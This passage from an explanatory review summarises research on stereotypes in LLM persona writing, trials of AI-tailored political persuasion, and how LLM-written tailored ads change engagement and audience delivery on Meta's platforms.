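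How much such wording influences readers is also uncertain. *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions of belief-inconsistent information* notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether concrete or abstract wording has the stronger effect when information contradicts what people believe.

### What people write about themselves

A stereotype is easier to recognize when compared with what members of the group actually write. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (*A Tale of Two Identities*, 2026) collected 756 self-descriptions by asking 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day was like and which values guided them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as 1,512 personas matched to the participants.

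Human participants of every race wrote mostly about work, family and everyday life, while the personas wrote much more about race. "Heritage" was among the most distinctive words for Asian, Hispanic and Native American personas, "resilience" for Black ones, and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") for Hispanic ones. The personas' writing was also more cheerful. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48.

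Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the prompts told the models their race, while the survey only asked people to describe themselves. People also produce stereotypes when a prompt puts race first. Cheng and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Black and White Americans described themselves and then imagined being of the other race. The descriptions of imagined Black people contained the most stereotypes. Still, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more words from a list of stereotypes than the human writers did.

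Adding details to the persona helped somewhat. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains why details might help. Calling someone "the German" reduces them to one dimension, while "the 30-year-old woman from Germany" gives several. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared personas with only a race to personas that also had an age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The variety score rose from 1.62 to 1.71. People scored 1.91, so the details closed about a third of the gap. The formula in their paper can't produce scores much above 1, so the researchers may have doubled them, which wouldn't affect the comparison. Even with a full profile, words about race and culture remained prominent.

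### What a prompt writer can change

The simplest change is to replace an identity that has no bearing on the product with the relevant fact. A bank advertising cheap transfers could replace "for Hispanic women" with "for people who send money to relatives abroad every month". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly suggest that researchers who use identities only to get a wider range of answers could vary behavior or political orientation instead.

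If the task needs an author persona, the writer can try a name or a short interview, or add ordinary details such as a job and a daily routine. Several versions are worth trying. Tonneau and colleagues compared how models treated Black and White users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight, the direction of the difference depended on how the prompt signaled race. A prompt tested with only one wording may therefore pass an identity swap test just because the model did not detect the identity.

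The experiments used self-descriptions, bios, survey answers and short texts about individuals, so applying their results to advertising is an inference. The prompt "Describe yourself" encourages a model to write about the persona's identity, while an advertisement has to cover a product, which might leave less room for stereotypes. But Cheng and colleagues found the same patterns in stories, which also need a plot. The phrase "martial arts" distinguished stories about Asian characters, while neutral words such as "town" and "shop" distinguished those about White characters.

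Weeber and colleagues provide the closest evidence on political copy. Their study included requests for help with writing about political issues, and the user's identity significantly changed the stance of these texts in only 3 of 18 comparisons. But they measured only which side each text took, so they would have missed texts that kept the same position but addressed their readers as a stereotype.

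## Trials of political messages tailored to the reader

Microtargeting means using data about narrow groups or individuals to tailor messages to them. Language models make it cheap because a campaign can add each voter's details to a prompt and get a different message for each one.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared GPT-4's tailored messages with its generic ones and found no advantage for tailoring. A debate experiment seemed to show a large advantage, but its authors corrected that comparison in September 2026. In the largest trial so far, the estimated gain from tailoring was less than half a percentage point.

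### GPT-4 with the reader's details

Hackenburg and Margetts collected results from 8,587 Americans. Participants gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. While each person waited, GPT-4 wrote an argument of about 200 words for a fixed position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy. Participants then answered five questions about their support for that position.

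About 64% of participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own personal details. 10% read a message tailored to incorrect details, 16% read a generic message, and 10% read nothing. GPT-4 wrote a new message for each reader, so the results don't depend on a handful of messages, unlike those of the experiment with partisan author personas.

The table shows how much each kind of message changed attitudes, in percentage points. The last column is the effect of correctly tailored messages minus the effect of generic ones.

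| Issue | Correct details | Wrong details | Generic | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 | +1.65 (p = 0.171) |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 | −4.65 (p < 0.001) |
| NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 | −2.75 (p < 0.05) |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 | −0.66 (p = 0.547) |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 | −1.37 (p = 0.226) |

Tailoring made GPT-4's messages significantly less persuasive on sanctions and NATO. It seems to have helped on digital privacy, but messages tailored to the wrong person worked just as well, so any advantage did not come from matching the reader. None of the messages changed opinions on renewable energy, probably because most participants already supported the position.

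The tailored and generic prompts differed in more than the personal details. The tailored prompt described GPT-4 as a specialist in microtargeting and told it not to mention the details openly, since readers didn't know it had them. The generic prompt described it as an expert in political persuasion. These differences may account for some of the loss. Comparing messages based on correct details with messages based on wrong ones is a cleaner identity swap test, and on average it showed no significant difference either (p = 0.152).

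Readers barely noticed the tailoring. Readers of a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would best persuade somebody "somewhat similar" to themselves, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

### Calculating the gain from tailoring

A tailored message can have a large attitude effect and still be a waste of personal data. The gain from tailoring is the effect of the tailored message minus the effect of the generic one. Both effects are differences from the same control group, so the control group cancels out:

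(tailored − control) − (generic − control) = tailored − generic

In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 points and untailored messages by 6.20, a difference of −1.37 points. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 3.6-point loss from tailoring to a gain of slightly less than one point.

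Narrowing that range takes a very large sample. If a campaign measures support on a 100-point scale and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, it needs about 15.7 × 25² ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* points.

- To detect that a message has an effect of 6 points, it needs about 270 people per group.
- To detect that tailoring adds 1 point, it needs about 9,800.
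- To detect that tailoring adds 0.43 points, it needs about 53,000.

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many participants. Asking participants for their opinions before they read the message reduces the number required, because researchers can then subtract much of the variation that already existed. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, each number in the list falls by 64%, and the last becomes about 19,000.

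Hackenburg and Margetts had about 1,400 readers of generic messages across four issues. With that many readers, they could have missed a one-point gain from tailoring, but not a five-point gain.

### A debate with personal data

The most often cited result in favor of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side, then replied to the opponent's arguments and wrote a conclusion. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

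Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.2% higher odds (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) of agreeing more with their opponent's side afterward than those who debated a human without such details.

An 81.2% rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the number of people persuaded. For example, if 40 of 100 people agreed with their opponent's side after debating a human, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, or about 55 people in 100, with a confidence interval from about 46 to 63. If only 10 people had agreed after debating a human, the same rise in the odds would bring the number to about 17.

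The paper also reports that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans "64.4% of the time". This isn't a separate finding, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 64.4%.

The 81.2% increase combines the effects of two changes: replacing a human with GPT-4, and giving GPT-4 personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human opponent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Odds ratios multiply, so adding the data raised the odds by a further 49% or so (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49). In the invented example, 45 people agree after debating GPT-4 without the data and 55 agree after debating GPT-4 with it.

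The paper, published in May 2025, described this gain as significant (p = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error. After correction, the gain is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), and they no longer conclude from this comparison that personal data helped. The result still leans towards a benefit, possibly a large one, but each of the two GPT-4 conditions had only 150 debates.

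A month after the correction, the preprint *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2% as the effect of personalization. It used the figure to justify tailoring the messages in every model condition, so its experiment has no generic persuasive message.

### How a debate differs from a message

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 many of the same facts as Salvi and colleagues did, so the choice of data is unlikely to explain why the results lean in opposite directions. The format might explain it, because people in the debates had to defend a side, which can harden their opinions, while readers of a single message did not. In every debate condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data, participants moved on average towards the side they had argued for.

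Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in style between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data. They suspect that the data instead changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they did not test this.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared both formats. In May 2024, 1,862 Americans took part in an experiment on immigration and 1,819 in one on how far teachers should bring political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

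- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's demographics and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, also with the person's details
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

Most of these shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, although the researchers calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points.

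Their analysis of the texts suggests a reason. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but GPT-4 apparently made much the same argument in both. When GPT-4o summarized the core argument of each text in one sentence, the summaries for the two kinds of message largely overlapped. The two findings are consistent if Salvi and colleagues are right that personal data changed the substance of the debates, but nobody has yet run an experiment that varies the argument and the presentation separately.

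### Nearly 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a large enough sample to detect a much smaller gain. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models.

This study tailored the conversation to people's existing opinions and demographics. In the simplest version, the model's prompt included the person's initial rating of the position and their written reasons for that view. The researchers also trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details. In a third version, a separate model used all of this information to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most.

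Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. This is good evidence that the gain is real but small. Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times the average gain from personalization.

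Conversation made a large difference here, unlike in Argyle and colleagues' study. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The conversations averaged seven turns, with a maximum of ten, but length alone may not explain the difference between the studies, because they also used different models and issues.

In a conversation, a model can answer an objection a person has just raised, even if it knew nothing about them beforehand. This advantage is easy to mistake for an advantage of microtargeting. Because a conversation is already somewhat tailored without personal data, giving the model a profile of the person may help less.

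### Personality and moral values

Supporters of tailoring can reply that demographics are a poor basis for it. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues pooled 702 experiments that matched messages to people's motives and found an average correlation of 0.20 between matching and persuasion. Motives are much closer than age or gender to the reasons people hold an opinion.

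Several experiments with language models have tailored messages to personality instead. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. The seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, an average of about 255 each. Sub-studies of that size can reliably detect only fairly large differences unless each person rates several messages.

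*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political ads tailored to personality. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged the matched ads more persuasive than generic ones, but this doesn't show that the ads changed their attitudes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) added pop-up warnings to such ads, and the matched ads kept an advantage.

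A model can also change a message's claims when tailoring it to a personality. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* reports that matching had limited and inconsistent effects in a first study, where the researchers did not control which features of a product or action each version described. For example, a travel ad that offers parties to extraverts and quiet beaches to introverts sells two different holidays. If each group prefers its own, that may be useful to an advertiser, but it doesn't show that people respond to a style that suits their personality.

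The evidence least favorable to tailoring comes from Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. They found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behavior, and that digital traces, such as online activity, predict only about 5% of the variation in personality.

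That second figure matters because a campaign can rarely give its audience a questionnaire. Explaining 5% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the trait follows a bell curve, a campaign with predictions that accurate would guess correctly whether someone is above or below average about 57% of the time. If a matched message gains 2 points over a generic one and a mismatched message loses 2, the campaign would gain an average of 0.57 × 2 − 0.43 × 2, or about 0.3 points.

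The value-framing hypothesis recommends tailoring messages to the reader's moral values. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. About half then discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o, which framed its arguments to suit their answers. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the increase had faded a week later.

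The other half had no conversation at all, so, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the benefit of matching from the benefit of talking to GPT-4o. Conversations that matched people's values more closely tended to persuade them more, but the researchers did not assign the closeness of the match at random. In the much larger British study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling the model to reframe its case in moral terms made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

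### What limits the gain

Tailoring helps only if different arguments work best for different people. Suppose argument A moves young readers by 6 points and older readers by 4, while argument B does the reverse. A campaign that uses one argument for everyone moves opinion by 5 points on average, and one that gives each group its better argument moves it by 6. If the campaign picks the wrong argument a quarter of the time, it loses half of that gain.

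Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages moved most people in broadly similar ways, and suggest that their four issues may have had arguments with broad appeal. Their main counterexample is a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues, in which messages chosen for particular groups had an advantage on some issues. Tappin and colleagues tested messages first and used machine learning to select the best one for each group, instead of relying on a model's guess. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report that in this experiment opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only with microtargeting, while opinion on a universal basic income moved with or without it.

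Hackenburg and Margetts also suspect that GPT-4 misjudges or stereotypes groups, as it may have done when writing as a partisan. These trials didn't test either idea directly. On NATO, messages based on correct details about the reader beat those based on wrong details by 4.66 points (p < 0.001), so GPT-4 had some useful information about its readers, but its tailored messages still scored below the generic one. It may have chosen an argument that seemed to suit the reader over the best general one.

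In the British study, asking for more facts made conversations 27% more persuasive, while personal data added little. The common claim that generic messages are already too strong to improve much therefore can't fully explain why tailoring has so little effect.

More demographic data does not seem to help either. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, each additional detail changed the effect by 0.13 points (p = 0.20), messages based on nine details did not significantly outperform those based on one, and no type of detail worked better than the others. The British study, which added people's stated opinions and reasons, is the best test so far of richer data. Neither experiment used years of messages, purchases or browsing, so such records could still produce a larger gain.

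Teeny and Matz argue for optimism about tailored messages. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, an article about their work, describes the advantage of individualized messages over generic ones as a common theme of the research. Teeny and Matz also wrote a letter cautioning against treating Hackenburg and Margetts' result as conclusive. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, and repeated that their finding was probably a lower bound because they had tested one model with one kind of prompt. The British study supports their view to the extent that it found a gain above zero.

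Results on behavior are just as mixed. Caffier and colleagues found that tailored appeals drew more donations in their second experiment but not in their first. They suggest that the human writers in the second did better because they were addressing their own demographic group, but this can't explain any improvement in the model's appeals. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports no significant increase in engagement from personalized text in live ads on Meta's platforms.

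### Weeks of ordinary use

All the attitude trials above measured the effect of one message or conversation on people who had agreed to take part. A chatbot that people use every day could learn more about them and return to a subject many times. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked for advice over five days, some from models that remembered earlier conversations or had their survey answers. Personalization changed how they sought advice and shared information, but the study was not about political persuasion.

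Velez and colleagues tested repeated political persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, and those who already used AI could import a description of their preferences from their usual assistant. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' existing opinions on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Because the control group's chatbot was just as personalized, the experiment tested the effect of repetition and could not isolate the effect of tailoring.

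Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open attempt at the end of the study moved it by 0.36. The chatbot had few chances to bring up the policy, and it never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. More exposure did not obviously help. The third of participants predicted to offer the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to offer the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

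Judging by these figures, tailoring might matter little in everyday use. In the British study, tailoring added 0.43 points, about 5% of the effect of a conversation with the basic prompt. If it also added 5% to an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups would need about five million people in each to detect the difference.

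## Ads written for men, women, young and old on Meta's platforms

In the persuasion trials, researchers decided who read each message. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram leave much of that decision to Meta, so tailoring an ad's text can change who sees it as well as how people respond. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, May 2026) tested both effects with real ads. Tailoring did not reliably increase engagement. It changed who saw the ads, but two of the three ads for older adults went to a smaller share of older adults than a picture with no text did.

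### One hike, three kinds of tailoring

The researchers had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write short Facebook ads for 20 Guardian articles about cities, travel and culture. The prompts described the audience as men, women, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. Some of the first 240 ads addressed the audience openly, while others showed no sign of tailoring, and more detailed prompts hardly made them more consistent. The researchers therefore sorted what the models had done into three approaches, then wrote a new prompt that asked for each one separately.

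An article about the GR20, a hard mountain trail across Corsica, shows how the approaches differ. The generic ad began "Ready for a life-changing adventure?" These are the versions for people over 55:

- **Restyled language** changes the tone or addresses the group directly. Gemini's ad began "Fellow adventurers (55+)".
- **Added themes** bring in ideas that the article doesn't contain. GPT-4o recommended the trek to "those who cherish life's challenges".
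- **Selected details** emphasize parts of the article that might suit the group. GPT-4o offered an escape from "modern life's hustle".

The approaches overlap. The restyled ad for young adults also adds a theme, since it includes a question about whether they are ready to "swap screen time for mountain climbs". The selected-details ads for men and women are nearly identical. Both begin "Escape the mental grind", and the main difference is that the women's ad has "beauty and solitude" where the men's has "raw beauty and rugged terrain".

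Each model wrote 12 tailored ads and one generic ad per article, for a total of 780. GPT-4o scored every ad from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the article, relevance to its audience, and persuasiveness. Ads with selected details scored highest for faithfulness, averaging 3.77 against about 3.3 for the other two approaches, but lowest for relevance. Restyled ads scored lowest for persuasiveness.

For the live tests, the researchers used only ads for the GR20 article. They used GPT-4o's scores to choose the top ad for each audience and approach, plus one generic ad, so all the results on real users come from 13 short texts about one hike. GPT-4o had written seven of them itself. For men, women and older adults, Gemini wrote the restyled ads and GPT-4o wrote the ads with selected details, so any difference in results between those two approaches could be due to the models.

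### Engagement in the live tests

The researchers ran a separate test for each audience in the United Kingdom. Each test compared five versions of the ad, all with the same stock photo: one with no text, the generic ad and the three tailored ones. Each version had a budget of €20 a day for three days and reached between 482 and 816 people. The table shows the percentage who engaged with the ad, which includes liking, sharing, saving or commenting on it.

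| Audience | No text | Generic | Restyled language | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

El Fraihi and colleagues report that none of the three approaches had a significant overall effect compared with the version without text (p-values from 0.33 to 0.65). However, their statistical model lets the effect vary by age and gender, so these p-values strictly apply only to its reference group, young men.

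In the pooled published figures, about 22.0% of people who saw a tailored ad engaged with it, compared with 20.6% of those who saw the generic one. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.9 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a very small loss from tailoring to a gain of about three points. The photo with no text also had an engagement rate of 20.6%, so adding the generic text did not increase engagement on average.

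Ads with restyled language had the most uneven results. Their engagement rate was 6 points higher than the generic ad's among women and young adults, but 2 points lower among men and 5 points lower among older adults. Each of the three larger gaps would roughly reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if tested alone, but none would be significant after correcting for all 12 comparisons between tailored and generic ads.

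Older adults did respond differently to restyled language in the researchers' model, which showed a significant negative interaction between being older and seeing that language (−0.62, p = 0.005). An interaction is the difference between an ad's effect in one group and its effect in the reference group. For older adults who saw restyled language, the odds of engagement were about 0.54 times what the separate effects of age and style would predict.

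El Fraihi and colleagues infer that some tailoring may do worse than no text at all. The raw rates for older adults don't support this. In that group, 19% engaged with the generic ad, 14% with the restyled ad and 13% with the photo alone, so the restyled ad did worse than the generic one but not worse than the photo.

The model's coefficients also imply that only about 10% of older people engaged with the generic ad, roughly half the raw rate in the test. One possible reason is that the model covers 12,586 people, almost the combined reach of all four tests. Its "older adults" may include people over 55 who saw the ads for men or women, and some of the negative interaction may be their reaction to lines such as "Men, conquer Europe's toughest trek!"

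The researchers also conclude that Meta's system favored the tailored ads, which generally cost less per engagement. Among young adults, for example, an engagement cost €0.10 with restyled language and €0.13 with the generic text. But cost per engagement is the money spent divided by the number of engagements, so it is largely another way of counting how many people responded. Meta's simulations showed a clear winner only for young adults, where the restyled ad had an 88% chance of being the cheapest. In the other three tests, the leading ad's chance was between 30% and 46%.

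### Why Meta's A/B test is not a true experiment

Meta's A/B testing tool divides an audience into groups at random, and each group can see only one version of the ad. Within each group, Meta's system still tries to show the ad to the people most likely to respond to that version. So although the full groups are comparable, the people who see the ad in each group may differ.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, illustrate the problem with the example of a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform may show the second ad to more nature lovers, who might have responded well to any ad from this landscaper. If the second ad does better, the landscaper cannot tell whether the message or the audience was responsible.

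The same thing could have happened with the GR20 ads. In an invented example, keen hikers engage with 30% of ads about hiking and other people with 10%, regardless of the wording. If keen hikers make up 50% of the people who see version A and 70% of those who see version B, the engagement rates are 20% and 24%. Version B appears 4 percentage points better, although the wording made no difference.

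This kind of imbalance is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on characteristics such as age, gender and past activity. It found a significant difference in 25% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one part-time, and they describe the imbalance as intentional, since it lets advertisers see how each ad would perform in normal use.

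They also found no sign of imbalance when the versions shared every setting, but only three tests in their sample met the strictest standard, and a wider search found just 17 more. They recommend, among other things, manually setting where the ads appear. El Fraihi and colleagues gave every version the same budget, schedule and bidding strategy, but they don't mention fixing the placement.

Meta also offers "Lift" tests, which withhold an ad from a random group of people who would otherwise have seen it. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in 3,204 of these tests. A Lift test can measure each GR20 ad's effect on the people it reached, but two ads would still reach different people.

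El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and present their results as a measure of how the ads perform in real use. In *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests*, Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used such tools and found that most, by contrast, wrongly presented their tests as randomized experiments.

### What people said they would engage with

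To see what people thought of the ads without Meta choosing who saw them, the researchers surveyed 800 people in the United Kingdom, 200 from each of the four groups. Participants saw the generic ad and the three ads tailored to their group, then chose the most appealing ad, the one they thought would most appeal to people like them, and the one they would be most likely to engage with online.

The table compares the answers to the last question with the live tests for two of the ads.

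| Audience | Chose generic as most likely to engage with | Chose restyled language | Engaged with generic | Engaged with restyled language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.3% | 14.4% | 21% | 27% |
| Men | 39.8% | 8.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Aged 18–24 | 36.1% | 18.3% | 20% | 26% |
| Aged 55 and over | 14.5% | 27.5% | 19% | 14% |

Only men engaged more in the live test with the ad they had said they preferred. Women and young adults strongly preferred the generic ad in the survey but engaged more with the restyled one on Meta. Older adults preferred the restyled ad in the survey but engaged more with the generic one.

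Survey answers and behavior agreed better for the ad with themes added for older adults. Older adults chose it most often in the survey (28.0%), and it had their highest engagement rate (20%). They were less accurate in judging one another's preferences. While 37.5% thought the restyled ad would most appeal to people like them, only 22.5% found it the most appealing themselves.

The generic ad was the most common choice in the survey among men, women and young adults, but votes for tailored ads were split among three options. Among men, 41.8% found the generic ad the most appealing, while 48.8% chose one of the tailored ones.

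Differences between the survey and the live tests could explain the reversals. A woman comparing four ads side by side may find "Women, escape the everyday!" patronizing next to a neutral version, but the same words may catch her eye when they appear alone in a feed. Annoyed comments also count as engagement, and Meta selected the people who saw the live ads. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what people will do, and the live tests don't show what they like. Ratings and donations diverged in a similar way in one of Caffier and colleagues' experiments.

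### How an ad's content selects its audience

Meta fills each ad space through an automatic auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on how likely Meta predicts the user is to respond to the ad, based partly on the ad's content. Meta (2025) says that it trained GEM, its largest advertising model, on ad content and on people's reactions to ads and other posts, and that the model's inputs include a user's age and location as well as a representation of the ad.

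Suppose that young women have often responded to ads that promise self-discovery. The platform will predict a higher response from young women to a new ad with similar words, so the ad will win more auctions to appear in front of them. The result is a delivery skew, a difference in who sees the ad that comes from the platform's algorithm, even when the advertiser hasn't selected a gender or an age.

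Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed how much an ad's content can skew its audience by gender. They ran one Facebook ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, with the same budget and no gender targeting. On average, men made up more than 75% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad, and women made up more than 90% of the audience for the cosmetics ad. The researchers then made stereotypically male and female images almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Ads with these images still reached audiences with much the same gender mix as ads with the visible versions. Users couldn't have reacted to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself.

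In that study, the picture accounted for nearly all of the difference between the ads' audiences. With only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40%, and adding a headline or text barely changed these figures. The person in the picture also affects who sees an ad. *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) found that pictures of Black people went more often to Black users, but also that pictures of younger women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over, so the system evidently does more than match people with pictures of people like themselves.

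Political content has the same effect. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, bought identically targeted Facebook ads with content from real campaigns. Registered Democrats made up more than 65% of the audience for Democratic ads, less than 40% for Republican ads and 47% for neutral political ads. The researchers also ran a neutral ad that took users to a neutral page but served a candidate's campaign material to Facebook's software. Delivery was still skewed, although users saw nothing partisan.

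### Letting Meta choose the audience

El Fraihi and colleagues tested whether text alone could cause such a skew, this time using ordinary travel ads with text written by a language model. They reran the 12 tailored GR20 ads in the United Kingdom with no limits on gender, age or interests. Each ad ran for 12 hours in 30 identical copies, with a budget of €10 per copy. For comparison, they ran the same photo and link with no text.

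| Ads written for | Share measured | No text | Restyled language | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Aged 55 and over | Aged 55 and over | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

The photo and link already went mostly to men, perhaps because men read more news or are cheaper to reach. The restyled ad for women, which began with the word "Women", lowered the share of men in the audience by more than 8 percentage points. The other two ads for women lowered it by about 4 points, even though one of them never mentions women.

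Among the ads for young adults, the one with selected details raised their share by about 8 points. It asks "Tired of feeling burnt out?" and does not mention age. For older adults, restyled language and added themes each cut their share from 14.1% to about 8%. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system did not associate the article with older people, and that the extra cues made the ad seem less relevant to everyone else without correcting this. But reaching fewer younger people would raise the older share, and it fell. The ad with added themes does not mention age either, so an explicit "55+" cannot be the only cause.

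The comparison with a textless photo is a more serious weakness, because it shows the effect of adding a particular text but not the effect of tailoring it. Perhaps any lively paragraph about conquering a mountain would have drawn younger users. The researchers had a generic ad but did not run it here.

The gender results partly avoid this problem, because comparing an ad for women with the matching ad for men is close to an identity swap test. The male share was 9.8 points higher for the men's ad with restyled language, but only 3 to 4 points higher with added themes or selected details. This supports the main conclusion that text can steer delivery by gender, at least when the text names the audience. But each combination had only one text, so an incidental word could account for the smaller gaps.

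Some of the reported significance results are also hard to reconcile with the published figures. The researchers report that added themes had no significant effect for young adults, but the rise from 40.9% to 45.7% is highly significant under a standard test on those figures. They count the rise for the restyled ad for men as significant, but it is not significant under the same test. The published shares are medians across the 30 copies, which may explain the mismatch. The largest shifts are significant under both calculations.

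### A larger share is not always more people

An advertiser may care more about how many women see an ad than about their share of the audience. For the same money, the photo without text reached 3,748 people, while the ads with text reached between 4,430 and 5,635. Multiplying these totals by each group's published share gives a rough estimate of how many people in that group saw the ad.

The restyled ad for women reached about 2,090 women, compared with 1,400 for the photo alone. But the ad for women with added themes reached about 2,280 women, and the selected-details ad for men reached about 2,150. Both had a lower share of women in their audience than the restyled ad, but a larger audience overall. This may be because women cost more to reach, so an ad that Meta steers towards them uses up its budget sooner.

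The loss of older readers also looks smaller when measured by the number of people reached. The photo alone reached about 530 people aged 55 and over, while the restyled ad and the one with added themes each reached about 390. That is roughly a quarter fewer, although older people's share of the audience fell by more than 40%. The ad with selected details reached about 710 older people, more than the photo alone, and their share barely changed.

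### Whether the main risk lies in who sees a message

El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that tailored ads may pose a greater risk by changing who sees what than by persuading individuals. Their results give this some support, since the shifts in delivery were large and mostly clear, while the gain in engagement was small and uncertain. One prompt is enough to produce such a shift, and the advertiser may never notice it.

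An ad's wording can change both who sees it and how well it persuades them. Which effect matters more depends on what the ad offers, since it is worse to miss a job vacancy than a hiking article. The two effects can be similar in size. Suppose an ad reaches 10,000 people and persuades 4% of them, whatever their gender. If its wording shifts 8.3% of the audience from men to women, it persuades about 33 more women and 33 fewer men, and the total stays at 400. If tailoring instead adds 0.43 points to the ad's effect, as it did on average in the British study of AI conversations, the total rises by 43.

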